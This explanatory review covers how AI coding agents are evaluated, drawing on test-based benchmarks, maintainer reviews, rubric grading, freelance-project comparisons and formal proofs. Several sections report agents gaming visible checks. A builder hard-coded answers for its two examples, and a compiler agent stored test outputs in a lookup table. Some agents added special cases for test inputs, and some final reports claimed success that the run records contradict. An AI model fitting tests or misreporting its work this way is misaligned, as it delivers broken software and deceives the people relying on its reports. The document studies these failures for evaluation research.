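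Some of the missing features look more like misunderstandings. The task first describes the visible components, including a resize handle that reports how far a user has dragged it. A separate list requires the code that stores and changes the column widths. In one Claude run, the library's handle reports the dragging as described, but only the demo calculates the new width. The agent may have overlooked the second list or thought the application was supposed to do this.

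Convenience probably played a role too, since using the library's keyboard navigation may have been easier than rewriting it. Keyboard navigation stayed in the library in 10 of the 11 runs in which the agent built a demo. In the React original, an application can attach keyboard navigation to the table almost ready-made, while selection and sorting come as objects that the application has to operate. Ma and colleagues consider this a possible reason for the difference.

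The paper tentatively attributes the agents' behavior to a lack of integrity rather than a lack of competence, because some of them spoke of matching what the tests would check. The final messages that describe complete libraries are consistent with either explanation. Clearer requirements would help an agent that misunderstood the task, but not one that read the requirements and ignored them.

These results come from one task and two versions of one product. The GPT agent bypassed the library in all five runs in which it used the tests, but this doesn't show how common the problem is elsewhere, and Ma and colleagues leave that question open. Access to the tests also led to the best work in the experiment. In four Claude runs, the demo passed every test and used the library for all four features, which no run without the tests came close to doing.

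### Good on the examples, bad on everything else

A larger set of tasks also supports the idea that an agent can satisfy the checks it sees and fail the wider request. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs or one that answers questions about a database. In ten of the 25 tasks, the builder starts from nothing. It receives written requirements and two example cases, and can submit up to ten versions. After each submission, it gets a score and feedback on the two examples. The researchers then freeze its work and test it on six cases the builder has never seen.

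Five builders each attempted these ten tasks, for a total of 50 runs. Eleven runs ended with at least 90 points out of 100 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. An LLM judge grades each result against a rubric and can give partial credit, so the scores are not shares of tests passed. A program that doesn't start, takes too long or produces nothing usable automatically gets zero.

All 50 runs averaged 11.2 points on the unseen cases, so the runs that had done best on the examples did no better than the others. A builder's score on its two examples did not predict how well its agent would work.

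In one of the eleven, the model Qwen3.6 had to build an agent for database analysis. It wrote a 2,073-line program that searches each request for phrases from the two examples and then runs queries written for those examples. The program's score on the examples rose from 38 to 99 over ten rounds and ended at 96. It failed all six unseen cases. In five of them, it stopped after a hundredth of a second because the request matched neither example.

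Most failures were less blatant, and fitting the examples doesn't explain all of them. Of the 270 attempts at unseen cases that left a log, 157 failed an automatic check, nearly always because the program crashed or ran out of time. The unseen cases also include, by design, requirements that the examples leave out, so an agent could do worse on the unseen cases even if its builder had paid no special attention to the examples.

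Five other tasks allow a fairer comparison. In these, the builder has to improve a working agent's score on an established benchmark, and the visible and unseen cases come from the same pool. The versions selected for the final test gained 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the unseen ones. The researchers found code fitted to the visible cases in 14 of the 25 runs. Part of the gap comes from luck, because the system picks whichever of up to five versions did best on a small number of visible cases. In 19 of the 25 runs, the chosen version led the runner-up by at most one solved case.

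The builders' own reports didn't reliably reveal the problem. In the tasks that started from nothing, 42 runs ended with a final report, and six of those reports made claims that the run's records contradict. None of the 19 reports that admitted failure or partial completion was contradicted, so in this sample admissions of failure were more trustworthy than claims of success.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of examples on two tasks, with three builds each time. These are the average scores on unseen cases:

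| Task | No examples | Two examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating scientific PDFs | 0.0 | 34.3 | 33.2 |
| Turning documents into slides | 4.2 | 33.5 | 15.2 |

Hiding the examples made the results far worse. An example shows the builder how users will start its program and what the output has to look like. Without one, the builder has to work these out from the written requirements. Adding two more examples did not improve the results further. The drop on the slides task could be chance, since separate builds under the same conditions often differed by that much.

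In another experiment on these two tasks, the researchers told the builder to invent more cases and test its agent on them. The average rose from 39.2 to 48.9 for PDFs and from 29.6 to 31.2 for slides, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation between builds. The gap also remained when the researchers rebuilt all ten agents with a time limit two and a half times as long for each case. The agents averaged 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the unseen cases. Those figures aren't comparable with the 9.9, because the researchers also changed the builder, the judge and part of the requirements.

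### When visible tests mislead

Visible tests can also mislead when the parts of a program work separately but not together. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large tasks, from a parser for the JSON data format to an operating system. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. Most agents scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests and noticeably worse on the hidden ones.

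In one attempt to build a database, the agent wrote separate code for joining tables and for grouping rows. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, partly because the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join. Agents also used deliberate tricks, though much less often. One agent that had to write a C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a lookup table. Its program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

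The same agent had earlier written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing its attempts discarded that compiler because it kept whichever version scored highest on the visible tests. So a developer who automatically keeps the version with the best test results can end up with a worse product, even if the agent itself isn't aiming for the tests.

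Zhao and colleagues go too far in calling the whole gap between the two scores "reward hacking". Combining features is harder than building them separately, so an agent that had never seen the visible tests might show much the same weakness. When the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap for the database fell from 35 to 9 percentage points, which suggests that the agent had lacked feedback it could use. The added tests didn't solve the problem for the compiler, where the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks the gap hardly changed.

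With smaller programs and exact requirements, there may be no gap. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small services, including one for booking rooms. Each had ten requirements and a few visible tests of normal use. The model built each service five times, and all 15 programs passed every hidden test as well as the visible ones.

The model's tests for its own programs were less thorough than the programs themselves. Sion and April planted 46 faults in reference versions of the services. The builder's tests caught 85% of them on average, while tests from a fresh copy of the same model that had not seen the builder's conversation or tests caught 95%. In one service, for example, a payment request had to stay linked to the user after a new login. The builder got this right in every run but never tested it, so its tests would still have passed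 if a later change broke it.

Evaluators can also restrict what the agent sees or changes. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses tests that contradict the task description, so an agent can pass only by taking a shortcut. Hiding the tests almost eliminated such passes but also lowered scores on ordinary tasks. When agents could read the tests but not edit them, those scores recovered, though some agents still added special handling for the test cases to their code.

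Showing only the results is not a reliable protection either. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), language models revised patches using model-generated tests, and 14 of 22 such patches failed the benchmark's hidden tests. The problem remained common when the models learned only whether the generated tests had passed. The agents that rebuilt the Fluent UI table also saw only test names and results. Hiding more from the agents would not have helped those tests detect a missing library, because none of the 222 checked whether the demo used one.

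## Would maintainers and clients accept work that passes?

A developer who opened the Angular projects from the Fluent UI experiment would soon have noticed that some had no usable library. Open-source maintainers do this kind of checking when they read each proposed change before merging it. They may reject code, even if it passes every test, because it duplicates something the project already has or ignores its conventions.

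A change *works* if the program then behaves as it should. It is *acceptable* if the maintainer or client responsible would accept it, and *useful* if that person ends up better off than without the agent. A reviewer can accept a change with a bug that nobody noticed. A correct and well-written change is not useful if checking it took longer than writing it would have.

### Maintainers review patches that passed

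In March 2026 METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, compared SWE-bench Verified's test results with maintainers' judgments. It hired four maintainers of projects in the benchmark: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. The study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, along with 47 of the human-written gold patches. They knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. They worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. The projects had fixed these bugs long ago, so the decisions were hypothetical, and a maintainer could have recognized a gold patch as code already in the project.

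The review differed from ordinary practice in two ways. Projects usually run automated checks on every proposed change, including the test suite and a style checker, but METR couldn't keep these running on such old versions of the code, so it told the maintainers that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any. Maintainers often insist on a new test with each fix, so this made the review more lenient.

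METR counted every patch that failed the benchmark's tests as unacceptable. That seems fair here, because in a side check the tests wrongly failed a fix for only one of 27 issues.

### Correcting for strict reviewers

The projects had once accepted every gold patch, but when maintainers reviewed these patches again, they accepted only 32 of the 47 (about 68%). Many of the rejected patches must have been close, since the maintainers rated 85% of the gold patches as at least 80% of the way to a mergeable change. Reviewers disagree about details, and a project's standards can change over the years.

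METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If the maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its corrected score is 0.34 / 0.68, or 50%. A model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%.

After this correction, the models scored 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, on average. Without it, the gap is 34.9 points. Together with the 68%, these gaps imply the following averages for the five models:

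| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 58% | 23% | 34.9 points |
| Corrected | 58% | 33% | 24.2 points |

METR says maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass, even after the correction, and The Decoder reported this under the headline *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The averages suggest that maintainers would not merge about 42% of passing patches with the correction and 61% without it, so "half" is a fair round number, given that the study's estimate is not very precise.

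The correction adds its own uncertainty. With only 47 gold patches, the true acceptance rate for human work could easily be 55% or 81%, and the model in the example would then score 62% or 42% instead of 50%. METR's error ranges don't include this uncertainty. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch, which means setting s to 0.68 and f to 0 in the formula for correcting a judge's pass rate. If maintainers accept one bad patch in ten, the share of passing patches that deserve a merge drops from 58% to about half.

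The gap doesn't depend on the correction. METR also used a second standard, less affected by reviewers' taste, that counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to a mergeable change. By that standard, the uncorrected gap was 23.8 points.

The corrected gap varies a lot by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn and 23 for Sphinx to 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the pytest figure may reflect one demanding reviewer as much as the project itself.

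### Why the maintainers said no

For each rejection, the maintainers recorded whether the patch failed to fix the problem properly, broke other code or was poor code, for instance because it was wordy or didn't follow the project's standards. The first two kinds are false acceptances by the tests. A patch rejected as poor code may still behave correctly, as the tests indicated.

The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced many more acceptable patches than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without properly fixing the bug. Claude Opus 4 produced hardly any more acceptable patches than 3.7, but it passed the tests on many tasks that 3.7 had failed, with code that the maintainers rejected only for its quality. Its test score therefore rose much more than its acceptance rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, which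 the tests don't measure. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

Whether test scores are rising faster than acceptance matters a great deal for forecasts. METR estimated that they were, by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When it counted only models that led the field at their release, which excludes GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores. The study covered only five models, so it can't establish whether the gap is growing.

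METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant maintainer approval. The exact values are uncertain because SWE-bench Verified has few long tasks, but METR considers the large difference robust.

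The agents might have written acceptable code under other conditions, and METR doesn't claim otherwise. Each agent had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas a human contributor usually gets feedback and revises. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. In some cases, a sentence about the project's conventions might be enough. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, and all the patches came from one harness. The 24 points measure what those models did in one try, and a current agent that can respond to review comments may do much better.

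### Half, or one in thirteen?

The TestJack audit refuted only 7.6% of the passing runs on the same benchmark. The two studies applied different standards to different models, so this doesn't contradict METR's result.

TestJack needs a witness test to refute a solution, so a clumsy patch that behaves correctly is not refuted. METR's maintainers could reject a patch for any reason, including a name they disliked. Only their rejections for faulty behaviour are comparable with TestJack's refutations, and even those rely on a reviewer's reading of the code, with no tests to confirm it.

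TestJack's 7.6% also comes from GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model than any that METR's maintainers reviewed. A stronger model probably makes fewer mistakes that the tests miss, and may also write tidier code. These figures don't show how much of the difference is due to the standard and how much to the model. Having maintainers review GPT-5.6 Sol's patches would separate the two effects.

### FrontierCode: writing the maintainer's judgment down

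Hiring maintainers to review every patch by every new model would be slow and expensive. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has them define their standards in advance instead. For the first version of its benchmark, which Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe, maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and the criteria for grading them, and spent more than 40 hours on each task. The criteria draw on several kinds of check:

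- **Behaviour.** Hidden tests check whether the change works. On tasks with many valid designs, a language model first adapts the tests to the names and error messages that the agent chose.
- **The agent's own tests.** These must fail on the original code, as fail-to-pass tests do.
- **Scope.** A program checks which files the agent changed and how much code it added. Sometimes a language model also checks that an edit stays within, say, one function.
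- **Project rules.** The project must still build and pass its own style checks.
- **Quality.** An LLM judge reads the change and scores it against a written criterion, such as whether it uses the project's usual design.

Maintainers mark each criterion as a blocker, meaning that they would refuse to merge a change that fails it, or as a non-blocker. If a solution fails any blocker, it scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets. Averaged over all tasks,

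score = pass rate × average score of the solutions that pass.

A score of 49% therefore means that a maintainer would merge at least 49% of the changes. If the passing solutions earned 85% of the available points on average, the share merged would be 58%.

One task shows what such criteria can catch. In a C++ project for checking data formats, the agent has to create a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning the program prints. The maintainer had made this requirement a blocker. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. The program prints the same text either way, so no test of its output could detect the difference. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest won't.

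Adapting the tests to the agent's code prevents false rejections like those in the pylint task. But it also lets a language model change the tests, and a change that goes too far could let a wrong solution pass. The quality criteria carry the same risks as any LLM judge.

To find weak criteria, each task's author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference and checks that it passes. Cognition's researchers also review each task. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over SWE-bench Pro, but they describe it in one place as a lower false-positive rate and in another as fewer misclassifications of any kind. Cognition keeps the tasks private, so outsiders can't check the figure.

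Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, keeps most of this method and raises the standard. Compared with version 1.1, its tasks come from 55% more projects, its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average, and it has 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if the prompt reports a bug in one part of the code and a parallel part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both without being asked.

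Every model scored lower on the new version, but the drops varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while the open model Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. Cognition changed the tasks and the criteria together, so we can't tell whether larger code changes or stricter grading gave the weaker models more trouble. The drops do show that the standard for "mergeable" varies between benchmarks.

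Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports the best published result, 49.1% for Fable 5.2. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) lists GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%, but Fable ran at its second-highest effort setting and Carbon at a medium one. Fable scored lower at its highest setting, which cost $44.70 per task, than at the next setting down. At a cheaper setting, it cost $6.72 per task and roughly matched Opus 5.5's best score.

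### What a fixed rubric leaves out

METR's maintainers read whole patches and could object to anything in them, but a rubric covers only the problems its author expected. If an agent makes a mistake the author didn't expect, its patch can clear every blocker even though a maintainer would have rejected it.

A rubric is more consistent because it applies the same criteria to every model, but those criteria reflect one maintainer's opinion. METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the human patches, so a second maintainer of the same project might well have chosen different blockers.

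The rubric can also be stricter than the project. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged. The reviewers often found rare cases that the merged code mishandled, and in one project an automated audit found a security hole. Some of the merged changes would presumably fail the rubric. If so, 49.1% understates how often real maintainers would have merged Fable's work, because they miss such problems. Grading the merged changes the same way would give FrontierCode a human baseline, which METR's study has.

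The prompt also leaves many of the thoroughness criteria unstated. OpenAI's auditors counted unstated requirements as flaws when an agent couldn't reasonably infer them. Cognition says that a good contributor infers a great deal from the code, and that users increasingly expect agents to do the same. Good contributors do work this way, but the fairness of each task then depends on how obvious the maintainer's wishes were.

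### The Remote Labor Index: would a client pay for it?

Clients often judge a finished product without looking at how it was made. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them for clients on freelance platforms. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the original brief and input files and must produce the deliverable.

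Trained evaluators then compare the agent's work with the professional's, using a three-point scale:

1. The work is worse than the professional's, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It meets the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The client would accept it, and its overall quality is better than the professional's.

The automation rate is the share of projects rated 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that work could satisfy the items and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. So they used a single overall judgment, the opposite of Cognition's choice.

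The evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. That figure meant little in the original study, because the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of the projects and two evaluators would have agreed about 95% of the time by chance. Recent models' work often passes, so agreement on it would be a much better test of the method.

The best automation rate has risen quickly since then, from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The scored set has 230 private projects, so the best agent went from about six acceptable deliverables to about 95. Random variation in which projects were chosen could move the latest figure by about six points either way, which is far too little to explain the rise.

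The index is weaker evidence about coding agents in particular. It covers 3D models, architecture, graphic design, video, audio, data analysis and web apps, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end development, which is work on the part of a website or app that runs on a server, because evaluators can't easily judge it in their web-based viewer. They also excluded projects that required talking to the client.

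An evaluator can see that an animation looks amateurish or that a floor plan doesn't match the brief, which no practical test suite could check. But code that nobody can maintain may look fine from the outside, and each evaluator has a fixed amount of time per project. Unlike METR's maintainers, the evaluators also know which deliverable is the reference, so their opinion of AI work could influence their ratings. They are also standing in for the client, and someone spending their own money might be fussier, or might accept slightly worse work for a tenth of the price.

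The 41.3% figure is also a share of the projects, not of the total work. The projects cost $633 on average but only $200 at the median, so a few large ones account for most of the money. The cheaper half of the projects makes up at most about a sixth of the total value. An agent that mainly completed small jobs could reach a high automation rate while earning little, so the team also reports the dollar value of the completed projects.

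In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the index and two similar benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. But they argue that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean that an agent could take over a whole job.

### Does accepted work save anyone time?

Suppose a developer needs w minutes to write a fix, r minutes to review an agent's patch, and accepts the patch with probability a. If the developer starts from scratch after every rejection, the expected time with the agent is r + (1 − a) × w. The agent saves time only if

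r < a × w.

The maintainers in METR's study accepted about 39% of the patches that had passed the tests. At that rate, an agent's patch for a bug that a developer could fix in 30 minutes saves time only if the review takes less than about 12 minutes. The 39% should not be corrected for disagreement between reviewers here, because a rejection uses up the developer's time whether or not another reviewer would have agreed with it. The real limit is higher than 12 minutes, because a rejected patch often contains most of the answer and the agent can revise it. This calculation also ignores the harm from bugs that the review misses.

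In early 2025, METR tested how AI tools affect developers' speed. Sixteen experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when they could. They had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still believed it had sped them up by about 20%. The leading models of the time could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR says the slowdown is slightly less surprising given the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers.

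That result concerns early-2025 tools used by people who knew their projects very well, so it doesn't show whether the agents of late 2026 save time. The developers' mistaken impression is still relevant, because much of the evidence about newer models consists of impressions. Franzen quotes an engineer at the software company Vercel who said that Fable 5.2 finished projects in a few days, with approval, after his team had spent weeks on them with other models. That may be true, but Anthropic chose the testimonial for its launch, and nobody knows how long the projects would have taken otherwise.

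Franzen suggests that companies measure how long a change takes to get through review and how often someone has to redirect the agent. Those are good measures of usefulness if a company compares similar tasks with and without the agent, preferably assigned at random as in METR's trial. But they don't cover what happens after a change is accepted, and neither do METR's maintainer study, FrontierCode or the Remote Labor Index. To find out whether accepted code keeps working, someone would have to follow the merged changes for months, count the resulting bugs and reversals, and compare those counts with the counts for human changes of similar size and difficulty.

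In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes how Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own organization. None met its standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's own index of AI capabilities.

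## Which errors can an evaluation design rule out?

A maintainer who reads a patch can spot a clumsy design that no test would catch, but can't tell whether the model reproduced the fix from its training data. Other evaluation designs miss different errors. In the table below, "excluded" means the error can't affect the score if the evaluators carry out the design properly. "Reduced" means the error becomes rarer or smaller, and "untouched" means the design has no effect on it.

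| Design | Memorization | False rejection | False acceptance | Metric artifacts | Judge bias | Failure to deliver what was asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tasks mined from repositories | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Excluded | Untouched |
| Newly dated tasks | Excluded | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Excluded | Untouched |
| Private tasks written for the purpose | Reduced | Reduced | Untouched | Untouched | Excluded | Untouched |
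| A working program as specification | Reduced | Reduced | Untouched | Untouched | Excluded | Untouched |
| Tests adapted to each submission | Reduced | Reduced | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| LLM rubrics | Untouched | Reduced | Reduced | Untouched | Untouched | Reduced |
| Human review | Untouched | Reduced | Reduced | Untouched | Reduced | Reduced |
| Formal proof | Untouched | Untouched | Excluded for the stated property | Untouched | Excluded | Untouched |

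Memorization here means recall of the solution, not general knowledge of a project. Judge bias includes the biases of human judges. The first four designs rule out judge bias only when they use fixed tests for grading, as they usually do.

Evaluators can combine designs, as FrontierCode does with private tasks, adapted tests and a rubric. A combination can cover more errors but also introduce others. A rubric, for instance, may catch a missing library, but it brings judge bias into an evaluation that had none.

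No evaluation design can rule out metric artifacts, because evaluators always have to choose how to combine verdicts into a score. But they can make that choice easy to check. *sudo L7* (2026) tests whether coding agents can act like senior engineers on 60 tasks. Its LLM grader is not told how serious each criterion is. The researchers apply the severity weights after grading, so they can recompute every score under another rule without regrading.

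### Cells that need an argument

**Newly dated tasks** rule out recall of the fix only until someone trains a model on newer data. Some researchers look for memory by comparing an agent's patches with the gold patches. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) found that four leading models' patches were generally identical to the gold patch less often on SWE-bench-Live, which has newer issues, than on SWE-bench. Memory could explain the difference, but the paper suggests a simpler reason, that the newer tasks are harder and have fewer obvious solutions. The GPT and DeepSeek models in the study also submitted patches identical to each other's on 36% of the SWE-bench tasks that both solved, and on 37% of such tasks in SWE-bench-Live. Many small bugs evidently have one natural fix, so a match with the gold patch is weak evidence of memory.

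**Private tasks** reduce memorization but can't rule it out, because outsiders have to trust the company that holds them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for example, it reported 73.1% on a benchmark called "Expert-SWE (Internal)" without giving results for other companies' models or explaining how it had built and checked the tasks (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*).

People who write a task from scratch can make the instructions match the tests, which reduces false rejection. Writing new tests does not by itself reduce false acceptance. DeepSWE's purpose-written tests accepted about a quarter of the wrong solutions, roughly the same share as SWE-bench's.

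New tests can also reject far more correct code than old ones, especially if a language model writes them. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), test suites written by models for short programming tasks accepted only 4% to 44% of the correct solutions. The researchers then discarded every suite that rejected a known correct program, which left fewer usable suites. The false rejection rate fell from a range of 58% to 92% to 5% or less, and the remaining suites still rejected 83% to 100% of the wrong solutions. Most benchmarks check their tests against one correct solution, the gold patch, and this result is a good reason to use several.

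Finding several correct solutions is harder for large projects. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) provides 82,579 patches for 619 tasks, which researchers can use to see what a new test accepts and rejects. But it labels a patch correct if it passes the benchmark's own tests. 110 of the tasks come from DeepSWE, where the TestJack audit refuted more than 40% of the passing runs. A better test could score badly on SWEPatchTest because it rejects code that the old tests wrongly accepted.

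**Adapted tests** reduce memorization slightly, because remembering an arbitrary name like `get_annotation` no longer helps a model. They don't reduce judge bias, because a language model decides how far to adapt them. *AfterVibe* (2026), which grades regenerated versions of earlier code changes, sensibly lets its grader repair a test only if the test fails because of a structural mismatch, and never lets it edit the agent's code. The score is the share of tests that pass, excluding skipped ones, so a solution gets full marks if the grader skips four tests out of ten and the other six pass.

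**Failure to deliver what was asked** is not addressed in most rows because ordinary tests check what a program does and ignore the other conditions in the request. Evaluators can sometimes write tests for those conditions too. *SWE-Gate* (2026) grades each patch with one set of tests for the fix and another for the task's constraints. Of the 644 patches from four models that passed the first set, 221 (34.3%) failed the second. This works only for constraints that someone thought of and could turn into a test. A rubric or a human reviewer can cover more of the request but introduces the reviewer's own errors. METR's maintainers, for instance, rejected 15 of the 47 human-written gold patches.

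### Does "Building to the Test" avoid three errors?

Ma and colleagues write that their experiment with the Fluent UI table avoids memorization, metric artifacts and judge bias "by construction". They are mostly right about memorization, right about judge bias for most of the scores, and wrong about metric artifacts.

On **memorization**, they argue that the training data contains no Angular library with the same components as the React table. If so, an agent had no finished answer to recall, and the design protects against memorization much better than SWE-bench does. The training data could still include plenty of Fluent UI code and many other Angular tables. That probably matters less than usual, because the agent is given the complete React code and doesn't need to recall how the table works.

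The agents also had unrestricted internet access and could install any package or copy any repository. An argument about training data doesn't cover what an agent downloads during the run. The agents' logs would show whether any of them borrowed a similar component.

The 222 tests rule out **judge bias** for the runs that came with a demo, because they apply the same criteria whoever built the table. The scores of the other runs are less certain, because the researchers wrote demos for them and included an adapter where the library didn't fit the tests. An adapter could supply behaviour that the library lacks or break behaviour that works. Ma and colleagues published the six demos, so others can check them.

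Fixed tests do not remove **metric artifacts**. They make each verdict repeatable, but someone still has to decide what to count. The 12 runs with access to the tests can produce three very different scores:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average share of tests passed | 97.6% |
| Runs that passed all 222 tests | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Runs that passed all 222 tests and used the library for all four features | 4 of 12 (33%) |

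The six runs without access to the tests passed 76% of them on average, but none passed them all. Scoring by the share of the 222 tests passed also weights each feature by its number of tests. Column resizing has 29, so a table whose columns can't be resized at all could still score 87%, though a user who needs that feature would weight it differently.

The React original and eight Angular projects with very different code all passed the 222 tests. The tests therefore accept more than one way of building the table, which is better evidence against false rejection than most benchmarks have. False acceptance is still possible, though the researchers addressed part of it by auditing the libraries separately.

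### What a formal proof adds

A test checks a program on one input, while a formal proof shows that the program has a certain property for every input in a defined set. Someone first states the property in a mathematical language. A person or a language model then writes the proof. A program called a proof checker verifies every step, so the evaluator doesn't have to read the proof or trust whoever wrote it.

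Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest demonstration so far with existing software. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All of them are in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzz-tests libraries by running them on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes.

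*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian-language news site OpenNET, reports that the team automatically converted the fuzz tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 MB could make the compiled program fail. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of them. The finished proofs run to about 180 million lines. In the process, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

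EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out what the proofs cover. An entry point is the small program through which a fuzz test calls a library. For 239 of them, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers only the parts of a library that these entry points call.
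- It applies to code compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that few laptops or servers use, and it assumes that the processor and Linux behave as the team modelled them.
- It doesn't say that the output is right. A decompression library that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy it perfectly.

The last limit is the most important for grading, because a proof is only as useful as the property it proves. OpenNET also reports a proof that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for its data format. That property is much closer to what users mean by "works", and the standard long predates any attempt to prove this code correct. Few bug reports on GitHub come with a comparable specification.

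*SWE-Proof* (2026) uses formal specifications to grade fixes for real GitHub issues. The researchers had an auditor write new tests for patches that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified, and the auditor overturned 26.8% of the patches. They also had agents write their own specification for each issue. A stricter check lowered the agents' average score by 27.0 points when the specifications were in EARS, a format for writing requirements in structured English, but by 0.1 points when they were formal.

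This is strong evidence that proofs catch errors that tests and careful English miss, but 26.8% is probably too high an estimate of the share of wrong patches. A new test counted if the gold patch passed it and the agent's patch failed it, but two patches can differ in ways the issue didn't require, as in the matplotlib canvas example.

A formal specification can contain the same mistake. If its author copies an accidental detail of the gold patch into it, a correct solution that lacks the detail will fail. The agent also has to write a proof, so a correct program can fail because the agent couldn't prove it correct. Formal proof therefore doesn't prevent false rejections and may increase them. It also doesn't rule out memorization, since a remembered patch is as easy to prove correct as a new one.

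### Reading one score: 80.5% on SWE-bench Verified

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80.5% on SWE-bench Verified when Yao and colleagues ran it for their TestJack audit. The table shows what that score would be if each published correction applied to it in full.

| Correction | Where the estimate comes from | 80.5% would become |
|---|---|---|
| Remove passes refuted by TestJack | The same runs of GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.4% |
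| Remove passes that fail stricter tests (SWE-ABS) | 30 leading agents on the leaderboard | 64.6% |
| Remove passes overturned in SWE-Proof's audit | That study's own agents | 58.9% |
| Drop tasks whose fixes the model has probably seen | An agent running the model Doubao-Seed | 76.3% |
| Disguise the projects | GPT 5.1, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-v4-Flash and, on 300 tasks only, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 66.1% to 74.5% |
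| Drop tasks that an automated audit flagged as flawed | The average of several models | 88.5% |

Adding these figures up would not give a meaningful true score. Using the second, fifth and sixth rows, for instance, we would subtract 15.9 points for wrong code and up to 14.4 for memory, then add 8.0 for flawed tasks, and get about 58%.

**The corrections come from different models.** A correction measured on one agent need not fit another, because agents make different mistakes and have memorized different things. Only the first row concerns the runs behind the 80.5%. Some corrections are uncertain even for the model they came from. Wu and colleagues found that the Doubao-Seed agent solved 394 of 500 tasks (78.8%), but only 130 of the 174 whose fixes it had probably not seen (74.7%). Those 174 tasks are harder. If the agent had matched its success rate on the full set at each level of difficulty,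 it would have scored 76.3% on them, so the harder mix explains about 2.5 of the 4.1 points it lost, and chance could easily explain the rest.

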